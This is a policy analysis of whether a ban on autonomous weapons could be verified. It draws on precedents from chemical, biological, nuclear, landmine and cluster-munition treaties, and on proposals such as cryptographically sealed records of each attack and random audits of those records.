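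The point about speed looks right, since the experts in Geneva needed three years just to agree on their set of elements. The point about physical plants is only half right, because it depends on the stage of development. Lamberth and Scharre note that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which is probably beyond a small laboratory. Once trained, though, the model is a file that others can copy, steal or adapt, and running it takes far less equipment.

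Integration matters more than either. Military and civilian uses are about as hard to tell apart in nuclear technology as in AI, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear technology a low score on all four attributes. States accepted intrusive inspections anyway, because nuclear facilities are mostly cut off from everything else. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military concern. It would be harder to limit what an inspector learned from a model that an army uses for logistics, intelligence and planning.

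### Politics and narrower bans

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies "all else being equal", setting aside the balance of power, domestic politics and whether the rivals want a deal. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the design of inspections matters little until both sides are open to an agreement in principle.

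Nobody had proposed inspections at the Geneva talks for Russia and the United States to refuse, so the trade-off between transparency and security can't have directly caused the failure in November. It may have discouraged governments from proposing inspections in the first place. Türkiye insisted that nobody would have to share source code or training data, which suggests that some governments were already worried about disclosure. Bad relations don't make agreement impossible either. States have managed arms control in tense periods as well as in better ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website.

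A second weakness is that the theory scores whole technologies, while a treaty may restrict only one use. Chemistry is used throughout the civilian economy, so a treaty to control all of it would be hopeless. Vaynman and Volpe instead score chemical weapons, which they find had only a niche role in armies, and this lets them explain why states accepted inspections. The score therefore depends heavily on where the scorer draws the boundary, and their scoring instructions include a check on whether a different boundary would change the result.

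If a treaty covers "software that selects and attacks targets" instead of AI as a whole, integration falls, at least for now, because far fewer offices use such software. That might move autonomous weapons out of the dead zone and into the same group as nuclear technology, where inspections are necessary but tolerable. However, inspectors would have fewer places to visit but could still expose secrets at each one, because the targeting software shares a computer with a drone's navigation and its defences against jamming, which the army has good reason to protect.

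How hard a ban is to inspect also depends on which step it restricts. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place at a few large plants. Building the weapon is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on it would require far more intrusive inspections. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material. Connecting a model to a drone's weapon, the step campaigners most want to ban, resembles building the bomb and is harder to inspect than training.

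States could also widen a ban to cover civilian technology, so that no one has to tell it apart from military technology. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made limits on motorised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have accepted the economic cost, and nobody would accept the cost of banning general-purpose AI to stop its use in weapons.

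Lamberth and Scharre are less pessimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. They agree that a ban on all military AI is unworkable but think states could prohibit particular uses. Their evidence comes from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when governments faced a similar problem with industrial technology. Those governments wrote rules for poison gas, exploding bullets, submarines and aerial bombing, rather than trying to ban chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Several of the rules collapsed in wartime, but not because the weapons were hard to define or to separate from civilian technology. The submarine rules failed because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the law required, exposed itself to attack.

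In their account, a ban's success depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible or destabilising people think it is. States have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Feasibility covers whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it and check that others do, and how many countries have to take part. This framework includes the politics that Vaynman and Volpe leave out, but it is looser. It doesn't specify how much each factor matters, so two people could apply it to the same weapon and disagree.

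Autonomous drones are hard to cover with a treaty because armies expect them to be very useful, and governments disagree about whether they would make war worse or better for civilians. Checking compliance is also difficult, and so many countries can build drones that a treaty would need many members.

A rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons has better prospects. Few states would have to join, the rule is simple, and most governments can see the danger in breaking it. But it would be no easier to verify. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably couldn't observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system. For some bans, then, it is more realistic to hope that states will want to comply than that anyone will be able to check.

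## How did earlier bans on weapons with civilian counterparts fare?

The closest precedent for a ban on military AI is the Chemical Weapons Convention, because companies that make pesticides, plastics and dyes handle substances that can also be used to make poison gas. The convention has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

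### Chemical weapons

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons by purpose because a list of forbidden chemicals would have gone out of date as soon as someone invented a new one. Under the treaty text, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC* reproduces, a toxic chemical or an ingredient for one is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, but a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it onto a helicopter to drop on a town. The criterion also made it illegal for attackers to use a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although the agent was not then on any of the convention's lists.

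A ban on autonomous weapons could use a similar test. Intent is hard to prove, which is why the chemical treaty mentions types and quantities. If a country buys fifty tonnes of a nerve-gas ingredient and has no factory that needs it, the purchase is suspicious. The type of software or data a company holds can also be evidence of intent, since a roof-inspection company has no use for thousands of labelled pictures of tanks or for code that operates a weapon release. Quantity doesn't help to show intent in this case, because software is so easy to copy.

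The convention also has three lists, or schedules, but they determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical, not whether it is legal. Companies tell a national authority what they make, use and trade, and the authority reports to the inspectorate. The figures below come from the annual report of the OPCW (2025).

| Type of site | Example | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
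| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, for plastics or as a poison gas | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Other organic chemical plants | Formaldehyde, for glues | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

At that rate, inspectors would visit a plant in the last group about once every 32 years. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors check the company's declaration and confirm that the site isn't making any Schedule 1 chemical. In 2024 they asked for more information in the declarations after 108 of the 200 visits, but recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance.

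The inspectorate also compares what exporting and importing countries report. Even though the substances can be weighed, the reports did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to need declaring. Most of the mismatches may be clerical, but a real diversion could easily be hidden among so many.

Chemical companies mostly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain held "intensive consultations" with its industry before the convention took effect there, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *OPCW inspection guidance*. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify it, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined. AI companies have no comparable commercial reason to want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

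Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only the sites that governments declare. To deal with hidden sites, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council of the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, can stop the inspection.

The accused state can still protect its secrets. It may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, and it can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country before letting them into the site. These terms are tolerable for chemical inspections because chemicals leave residues. In August 2025, inspectors in Syria sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories still found a warfare agent and its breakdown product. But an inspection for banned software would achieve little under the same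 terms, because the host could log off the computers or use the 108 hours to delete the files.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but no member had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The inspectorate can't open an investigation on its own initiative, as its director-general reminded members in a speech that October (OPCW (2025)). Members are probably reluctant partly because an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and will have helped to clear its rival if the inspectors find nothing. They have instead sent improvised missions, often at the invitation of the country concerned.

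*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. A request would have been more lawful than the bombing, but it is less clear whether an inspection would have uncovered much, given how Syria had treated inspectors up to then.

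**Syria** joined the convention in 2013. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and of all the declared chemicals that it shipped abroad. But the declaration was incomplete. Under questioning, the government amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and six warfare agents, among other things. Meanwhile, President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

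Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look further. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The inspectors' earlier work was of some use, since they had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was false, but it took a change of government to find the weapons.

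It also took years to establish who was responsible for attacks. A joint investigation with the United Nations ended in 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the convention's members voted to set up a team of their own, which no single state could veto. In January 2026 the team published its findings on an attack near the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016 (OPCW (2026)). According to Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* (2026), the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine, injuring at least 35 people. By then, more than nine years had passed since the attack and Assad was no longer in power.

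The OPCW's own penalty was light. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021 and restored them in July 2026 (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The suspension was unlikely to make a ruler fighting to stay in power change course.

More recent cases involve chemicals that are legal in other settings. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2024, two laboratories found the tear gas CS on a grenade shell and in soil that Ukraine said came from one of its trenches, but the tests did not show who threw the grenade. Britain and the United States accuse Russia of using tear gas and the more toxic chloropicrin, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Found Banned CS Agent in Ukraine-Supplied Samples* (2025). Russia says it no longer has a military chemical arsenal.

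The allegations in Sudan again concern chlorine. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that African governments have left Sudan out of their latest group of members on the Executive Council.

The inspectorate also depends on its members for money. In November 2026 it was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The director-general told staff that operations would pause in December.

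### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test. *CWC Article by Article*, an American guide to the chemical treaty, quotes it as banning biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Quantity is a weaker sign of purpose for germs than for chemicals, because a laboratory may lawfully keep a vial of anthrax to develop a vaccine, and technicians can grow a dangerous amount from it in days with the same fermenters that drug companies use. AI models are similar in that one copy is enough to make more.

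The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange information every year, but many don't. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union, which had a veto, cheated on a huge scale. Soon after signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Some of its scientists developed vaccines and drugs, which made the cover convincing, while others worked on turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected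 to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

An army could hide work on autonomous weapons in a civilian institute in much the same way, without risking an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, because software can't infect people nearby. Engineers on a banned AI project might still defect or leak, as Pasechnik did, and he revealed more than satellites had. But Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about fifteen years before he left. A small team adapting an existing model would have far fewer potential informants.

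The Soviet case shows what a state could get away with when nobody inspected it, but not whether inspectors would have caught it.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry had opposed routine visits out of concern for its trade secrets.

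The drug companies had more to fear from visits than chemical manufacturers did. A drug company's most valuable secret might be a microbe it had spent years engineering, and an inspector who took a sample could carry away the means of making the product. AI companies would have the same objection, since an inspector who copied a trained model for testing would have the product itself. It is hard to say how much the industry's opposition mattered in 2001, because the Bush administration had its own security objections and was sceptical of arms control treaties in general.

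Nobody has revived the draft. In IDSA's *CBW Magazine* (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby say they think the convention is unlikely to become stronger soon. They argue that any later attempt to strengthen it will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

### Nuclear energy

Nuclear inspectors can count the materials a bomb requires. Nobody can build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, radioactive and difficult to make. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons therefore agree to account for all their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts. These checks are known as safeguards.

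They resemble a stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides a plant into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. From time to time the staff measure everything inside, and inspectors check the books, weigh containers and take samples. Then they calculate the material unaccounted for:

*unaccounted for* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 210 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 202, they need to know where the other 8 went, because 8 kilograms is the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

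Measurement errors add up in a large plant. If a factory separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten times the loss that inspectors are trying to detect. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

Iraq evaded this system without falsifying the accounts. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme. One of the enrichment methods dated from the American bomb project of the 1940s, and Western analysts had not expected anyone to use it again.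 Before the war, inspectors had checked the accuracy of Iraq's declaration but not whether it left anything out. Syria exploited the same gap two decades later.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Besides their nuclear material, states that accept it have to report activities such as related research and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely. States can still decline the protocol, and Iran, which had been applying it voluntarily, stopped in 2021.

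Military AI shares the problem that Iraq exposed. An army could show inspectors a lawful project in one building and run a banned one next door. But there is no material that every autonomous weapon needs and few civilians have. Inspectors can't calculate how much software is missing, since the owner of a copied file still has the original, and swabbing a desk won't reveal what someone ran on the computer. The closest equivalent is the specialised chips that train large models, which inspectors could count. However, a count would not show what the chips were computing, and a drone needs very few of them.

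### Bans without inspectors

Protocol IV (1995) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of those can also damage eyes. A limit on laser power would have banned useful equipment, and engineers might have found a way around it. The protocol has no inspectors, but Lamberth and Scharre judge that it has been successful so far.

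This looks encouraging for a rule about software, because it does not restrict the underlying technology. But in September 2026 the experts in Geneva chose a definition of autonomous weapons that disregards intended purpose. Their choice makes sense for drones. A laser built to blind people is a distinct product with its own design records, whereas an army can say it designed a drone for pilots and added the targeting software as a spare function. Systematic use of blinding lasers would also be hard to hide, since eye doctors would see the same injury in many soldiers.

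Blinding lasers and autonomous drones perhaps differ most in military value. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them instead, so armies gave up little by accepting the laser ban. They expect much more from autonomous drones, particularly where jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The laser ban is therefore weaker evidence of how states would treat a ban they were tempted to break.

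**Landmines.** Talks in the same convention produced only weak limits on anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside it, and in 1997 they agreed on a complete ban. More than 160 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

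The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier watches the area and sets it off by remote control, but illegal if it has a tripwire. Its legality therefore depends on whether a person decides when it explodes, and a ban on autonomous weapons would have to distinguish between two versions of the same drone in much the same way. A tripwire is at least visible, but a soldier could add one in minutes, and the treaty mostly relies on its members not to do so.

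The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate. Members report their stockpiles and minefields to the United Nations each year, and campaigners do much of the checking. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published the *Landmine Monitor* since 1999, using researchers in many countries to compare governments' reports with casualty records, news coverage and accounts from the field. Campaigners can do this without access to army bases because mines stay in the ground and injure people for years. They could count drone strikes in a similar way, but could rarely tell which ones a machine had decided on.

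**Cluster munitions** scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until someone touches them. In 2007, governments frustrated with the consensus rule again left the Geneva talks and started what became the Oslo Process. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) identifies four differences from the Geneva talks. The participants agreed on the goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaigners. The resulting 2008 convention now has 111 members.

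The definition in this treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb is designed to detect and attack a single target. The negotiators wanted to avoid leaving unexploded bombs scattered across fields, and bombs with sensors were an improvement in that respect. Ironically for opponents of autonomous weapons, some of the governments that might now ban machines from choosing targets once made an exception for weapons that do something similar.

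Wan and colleagues recommend a process for autonomous weapons like the Oslo process, which produced the treaty banning cluster munitions. They acknowledge that the United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty and that Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions, but they argue that the treaty has damaged the reputations of those who use them. They don't measure that damage. Some evidence suggests the treaty influenced industry in countries that hadn't joined. Many banks and pension funds stopped investing in manufacturers, and in 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, announced that it would stop, citing falling orders and the political climate.

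That pressure might work less well on AI companies. Cluster bombs have no civilian customers, so investors who object to them know which product to avoid, and a manufacturer that stops making them loses only military business. A company whose image-recognition model ends up in a drone may earn nearly all its money from civilian customers and may not know about the drone.

### How common is inspection?

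Treaties with strong inspection are unusual. Wan and colleagues classified 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, into four levels of oversight:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has the right to check what states do.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports.
- **Consultation:** members can raise concerns, but no procedure obliges anyone to resolve them.
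- **No oversight:** the agreement provides none of these.

The last group was the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026.

The analysis was done in a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and it is rough in places. The article includes the SALT agreements of the 1970s in its account of independent inspection, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that the United States and the Soviet Union checked those with their own intelligence. The two countries also inspected each other under the INF Treaty, without an independent body. Counting agreements gives a minor regional deal the same weight as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sharp drop after the 1990s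 is probably real, since many treaties would have to be misclassified to produce a fall from 17 to none, but the 40 per cent figure depends more on how the researchers classified the agreements.

Wan and colleagues attribute the boom of the 1990s to a brief period when rivals felt vulnerable and trusted each other enough to accept inspections. That fits the end of the Cold War, but a count of treaties can't rule out other explanations. For example, governments may by then have dealt with most of the weapons that were easy to inspect.

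The four levels also describe a treaty's provisions, not whether its members obey them. Syria broke a treaty with one of the strongest inspection systems ever created, while the ban on blinding lasers has held without inspectors.

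## Can inspectors show that a human controlled an attack?

Inspecting the army's converted drone in its hangar would prove little, because a switch makes it autonomous and the army could change the software after the inspectors left. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. An inspector would have to show that no part of the code contains one.

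### Two missiles and a neutron count

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had an easier task when they used neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The Soviet Union wanted to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the Americans feared that some sealed SS-25 canisters might hold SS-20s. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 had one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons.

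In the summer of 1989, American inspectors took benchmark measurements at one base of each kind, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. After that, inspectors at a converted base measured each canister from the outside. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and look inside, whatever the readings.

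Warheads emit neutrons whether or not their owners want them to, and measuring them from outside the canister revealed little else. Even so, neutron measurement was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory.

The closest counterpart for a drone may be Mittelsteadt's idea of monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run. Inspectors could attach a monitor to an approved drone and look for changes in the pattern. But an army may update a drone's software every week, whereas a missile keeps the same number of warheads for years. The monitor might react to an update that only improves the map just as it would to one that adds a banned targeting mode.

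Mittelsteadt also suggests that inspectors read only part of the software. A drone runs separate programs for navigation, cameras, fuel and weapons, and the army could keep most of them secret if it let inspectors read the one that releases the weapon. Inspectors would assume that every closed program contains AI. Engineers would place a checkpoint between those programs and the weapon. This short piece of code might accept target coordinates from a closed program but reject an order to fire. The drone would pass inspection if only a human operator could give that order.

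This would expose far fewer secrets than a full inspection, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons are often too interconnected to divide this way. The idea also suits a drone that fires a missile better than one that explodes on impact. Steering the second kind is the attack itself, so inspectors would need to see the navigation software that the army hoped to keep secret.

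### Sealing the record of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks instead of weapons. Each attack by a remotely operated weapon would leave a sealed record, and inspectors could later ask the army to open it. Altmann (2024) adds some details in *Verification Is Possible*.

The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the code to the file or, in practice, make a second file with the same code. Mittelsteadt's example is the Book of Genesis in the King James Version, whose 39,808 words become a code of 64 characters. An inspectorate that holds the code learns nothing about the file, but it can tell later whether the army has handed over the original.

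Suppose the army has registered its armed drones with a treaty inspectorate, and a pilot uses one of them to fire a missile at a truck. The scheme would work like this:

1. The pilot and the commander unlock the control station with personal electronic keys, which identify them. The station records the video on the pilot's screen, a camera view of the pilot's hands, and every command.
2. At 14:03:10 the pilot, having marked the truck, orders the drone to fire. A device at the station calculates a hash of the record around that moment and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
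3. At 14:03:11 the missile leaves the drone. Another glass box, on the drone, detects the launch, notes the time and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
4. The station sends its code and time stamp to the drone, where the glass box stores them as well.
5. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the codes. The video and the other data stay with the army.
6. Months later, when the record can no longer help the enemy, the inspectorate asks to see it. It calculates the hash again and compares the result with the code it already holds.

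The time stamps matter because an order can't have caused a launch that happened before it. The station's code on the drone shows that the drone and the station were in contact. A drone that explodes on impact can't return its box, so Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the station just before the attack and that the station calculate both hashes.

Inspectors never see the targeting software under this scheme, and Altmann points out that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. But a hash only shows that nobody has changed a record since the box sealed it, and the record might have been false from the start. The army could feed the station old footage of a pilot's hands, or program it to issue an order as soon as the drone has picked a target. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and aim to make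 the evidence hard to forge. A forger would have to work quickly, because the box seals the record within moments of the attack.

The scheme also needs a working radio link. It has become fairly common for drones in Ukraine to fly without a constant link, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A pilot might lawfully choose a truck as a target, and jamming might then cut contact before the station sends its code. Inspectors would have to decide whether to accept the station's record alone. If they did, an army could blame jamming whenever the proof of contact was missing.

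Drones that the army never registered would leave no codes. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. An army could easily leave a few thousand off a register that long. Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons. That is plausible for an aircraft worth millions, but less so for a quadcopter that soldiers expect to lose on its first flight.

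Some details about secrecy also need work. Gubrud and Altmann want a state to be able to reveal only selected parts of a record, but inspectors can check a single hash only against the complete file, so the army would have to hash the video, the commands and the identities separately. A thief could also learn from the time stamps in the inspectorate's database when the army had attacked and how often, although the working paper describes the database as useless to a thief.

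The scheme is still a concept, and no prototype or field test appears to exist. In 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann wrote that the boxes and software still had to be developed and tested, and that researchers needed to study systematically how a state might cheat. Nuclear inspection is further along. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes how researchers rehearsed an inspection under an imaginary treaty that removes nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. They wrote a protocol, used radiation measurements to confirm that items were not nuclear, and arranged satellite images of the site.

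Governments could rehearse Altmann's scheme with a few drones and control stations before agreeing on any ban. Altmann also suggests that states could start sealing records voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

### How many attacks would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors couldn't study every attack in a long war, but a random sample might catch an army that cheats repeatedly. The following numbers are an invented illustration. An army has recorded 1,000 attacks, 20 of which no human controlled, and inspectors audit 100 at random. Each of the 20 has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the sample, so the chance that the inspectors find at least one is about

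1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same formula for spot checks on computer chips.

The result depends heavily on how often the army cheats. If only two of the 1,000 attacks lacked human control, the chance of finding one would fall to 19 per cent. That may meet Nitze's standard, but it would not satisfy campaigners who want to protect civilians from every such attack.

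The calculation also assumes that the army recorded every attack and that auditors recognise a violation when they see one. If they would recognise only half of the violations in their sample, the 88 per cent falls to 64 per cent. If the army kept the 20 attacks out of the records, auditors would find nothing even if they checked all 1,000 recorded attacks. The army might also claim that enemy shells had destroyed the files that the inspectors requested. A treaty could treat a missing record as a violation, but armies do lose control stations in war, and the rule would punish some honest ones.

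### Evidence from the battlefield

Outsiders may be able to gather evidence without the army's help. Kallenborn suggests measuring how fast drones react. If a drone responds to a sudden movement in a fraction of a second, a pilot probably didn't direct the response, though someone's sensors would have to record it. An army could hide this by programming a delay, but it would then lose much of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

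The number of drones is another clue. Hundreds of drones are unlikely to have a pilot each, and Altmann would be suspicious of a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control. But a large group might be following GPS routes that someone programmed in advance, a kind of autonomy that few people are trying to ban. Kallenborn therefore thinks it is more telling if the drones change their behaviour together when something unexpected happens.

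A captured drone that has no means of receiving a pilot's commands probably operated autonomously. A specialised AI chip is weaker evidence of autonomy, because it can also help a drone hit a target that a pilot has chosen. Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone can't choose targets. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, since a small drone may need only an ordinary processor to choose targets.

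Ukrainian investigators used this kind of evidence after a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting, says that they examined its wreckage and drones from other attacks. Some of the drones had not exploded, and the Russians had not encrypted their data, so investigators could look at images from the flights and work out from the code which objects the software had learned to recognise, including propane tanks. They concluded that operators had programmed an approximate destination, such as a petrol station, and that AI took over when the drone arrived.

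*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) identifies the drone's computer as a Jetson Orin module, made by the American chip company Nvidia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at a Washington think tank, called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. The code is probably better evidence that the drone chose targets itself. The chips have many uses, and both armies had already used AI to guide drones to targets that operators had picked. The findings come from one side in the war, although The New York Times published photographs of the drone and its computer module.

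Even this evidence might not prove a breach under the definition that the Geneva experts agreed two months later. Russia could invoke the exception for a "specific group of targets" by arguing that its operators picked the petrol station and the software only chose among the tanks there. Inspectors might learn from the code what else the drone would have attacked, but an army that knows about this case can encrypt the data on its drones or program them to erase it.

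Evidence about an earlier Ukrainian test is much weaker. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone company Aero Center, described a trial, reportedly held about two years earlier near the town of Chasiv Yar, in which ten drones cut their radio links, searched an area and attacked without human input. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred from this that the autonomous drones had killed them.

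Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and officially it doesn't field such weapons. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a link to an operator may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. If a ban had been in force, the public would have learned of this breach two years after it happened, and only because someone in the industry talked about it.

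Knowing what a drone can do doesn't show how an army used it, either. Kallenborn mentions a 2021 United Nations report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence procurement agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

### Restricting what outsiders can see

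Since software is hard to check, a treaty could restrict something visible instead. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and weapon mounts under the wings. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, including conventional ones, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up.

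Inspectors would find it easier to check a limit on size, payload or endurance. A drone that can stay in the air for only ten minutes has little time to search for a target, whether a person or software controls it. Such limits make autonomous weapons less dangerous, but they don't establish whether a human is in control. They are also difficult to apply to the smallest drones. A civilian quadcopter can carry a grenade, so an army could show inspectors a warehouse full of unarmed drones and keep the grenades somewhere else.

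Altmann would also have states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, much as European states already do for tanks, and let inspectors visit bases and watch exercises. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. That may be true of a large swarm built to destroy warships, but the reported test near Chasiv Yar used only ten drones and stayed out of public view for two years.

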